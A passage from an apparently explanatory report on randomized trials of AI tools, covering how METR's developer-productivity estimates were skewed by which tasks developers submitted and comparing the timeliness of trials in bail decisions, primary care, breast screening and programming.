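| All tasks | 1.5 hours | 3.0 hours | −50% |
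| Developers hold back three-quarters of the tasks that suit AI | 1.8 hours | 2.4 hours | −25% |
| They also abandon half of the submitted tasks that suit AI, if they must do them without it | 1.8 hours | 2.2 hours | −19% |

The second row is a fair comparison only for the submitted tasks. In the third row, the group without AI is also missing some of its longest tasks. METR saw both problems. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

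*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* notes that METR adjusts for how long developers expected each task to take without AI. This makes the estimate more precise, but it can't correct for the tasks that developers never submitted. METR concludes that its figures probably understate the speedup and that the data are very weak evidence of its size.

METR's pay cut, from $150 to $50 an hour, probably contributed to the refusals along with dependence on AI. The first study had some of the same problem, since the participant mentioned above had kept important or daunting tasks out of it. If many others did the same, part of the 19% slowdown may reflect which tasks they submitted.

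Fair comparisons become harder as people come to depend on AI, even with volunteers, because their unaided skills may weaken and the work itself changes. Some developers METR studied chose different tasks because they had AI agents, and some worked on other things while an agent was running, which made task times hard to measure.

METR is considering several remedies. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to accept the arm without AI, but would cost more per hour. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop developers from choosing what to submit, but those tasks would be less like their real work. Randomizing developers instead of tasks would make developers less selective about the tasks they submit, but people would be even less willing to join if they might have to work without AI throughout, and the estimate would be less precise.

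### Whether the answers came in time

| Trial | What people expected | What randomization found | The AI when the results appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail decisions, Dane County | The score would help judges | No change in the judge's error rate | Same formula still in wide use |
| Primary care, Kenya | Fewer errors and healthier patients | Better notes, no detected fall in treatment failures | Stronger models available |
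| Breast screening, Sweden | More cancers found with less reading | More cancers found, no clear fall in interval cancers | A version at least three years old |
| Programming, first METR trial | Developers about 24% faster | Developers 19% slower | Newer tools already in use |

The programming trial most clearly contradicted other evidence, which was mostly people's impressions and studies of simpler tasks or different measures of output. The Swedish trial supported earlier evidence that AI can find more cancers. The Kenyan trial confirmed that the tool improves notes but did not settle whether patients benefit.

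The bail trial's results have stayed useful the longest because the Public Safety Assessment is a fixed formula that is still in use. Imai and colleagues reported in June 2026 that dozens of US jurisdictions still gave it to judges. The Swedish trial's results came almost five years after the first screening, partly because interval cancers take up to two years to appear. A screening program that now uses a later version of the AI has to judge whether those results still apply.

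In Kenya, the outcome took 14 days to measure, but the results came out on June 26, 2026, 11 months after enrollment ended (NIHR Birmingham BRC, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, 2026). OpenAI already had a more capable model for health questions in the month enrollment ended, and Agweyu and colleagues describe their result as a benchmark for its time rather than a fixed estimate of what such tools can do. Penda could act on its own trial before a journal published it, but other clinics had to wait for publication.

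METR published its first results within about a month of the last task, but they still couldn't settle what the newest tools could do. A participant in that first study wrote that the models had improved strikingly since February 2025. By early 2026, METR thought developers were probably getting more of a speedup from AI than a year before.

However, some findings from a trial can still apply after newer models replace the one it tested. The finding that developers misjudged their own speed is about people, so it remains a reason to distrust similar impressions of newer tools. A new estimate of the speedup requires a new trial, and METR's experience suggests that finding people willing to work without AI gets harder as the tools improve.
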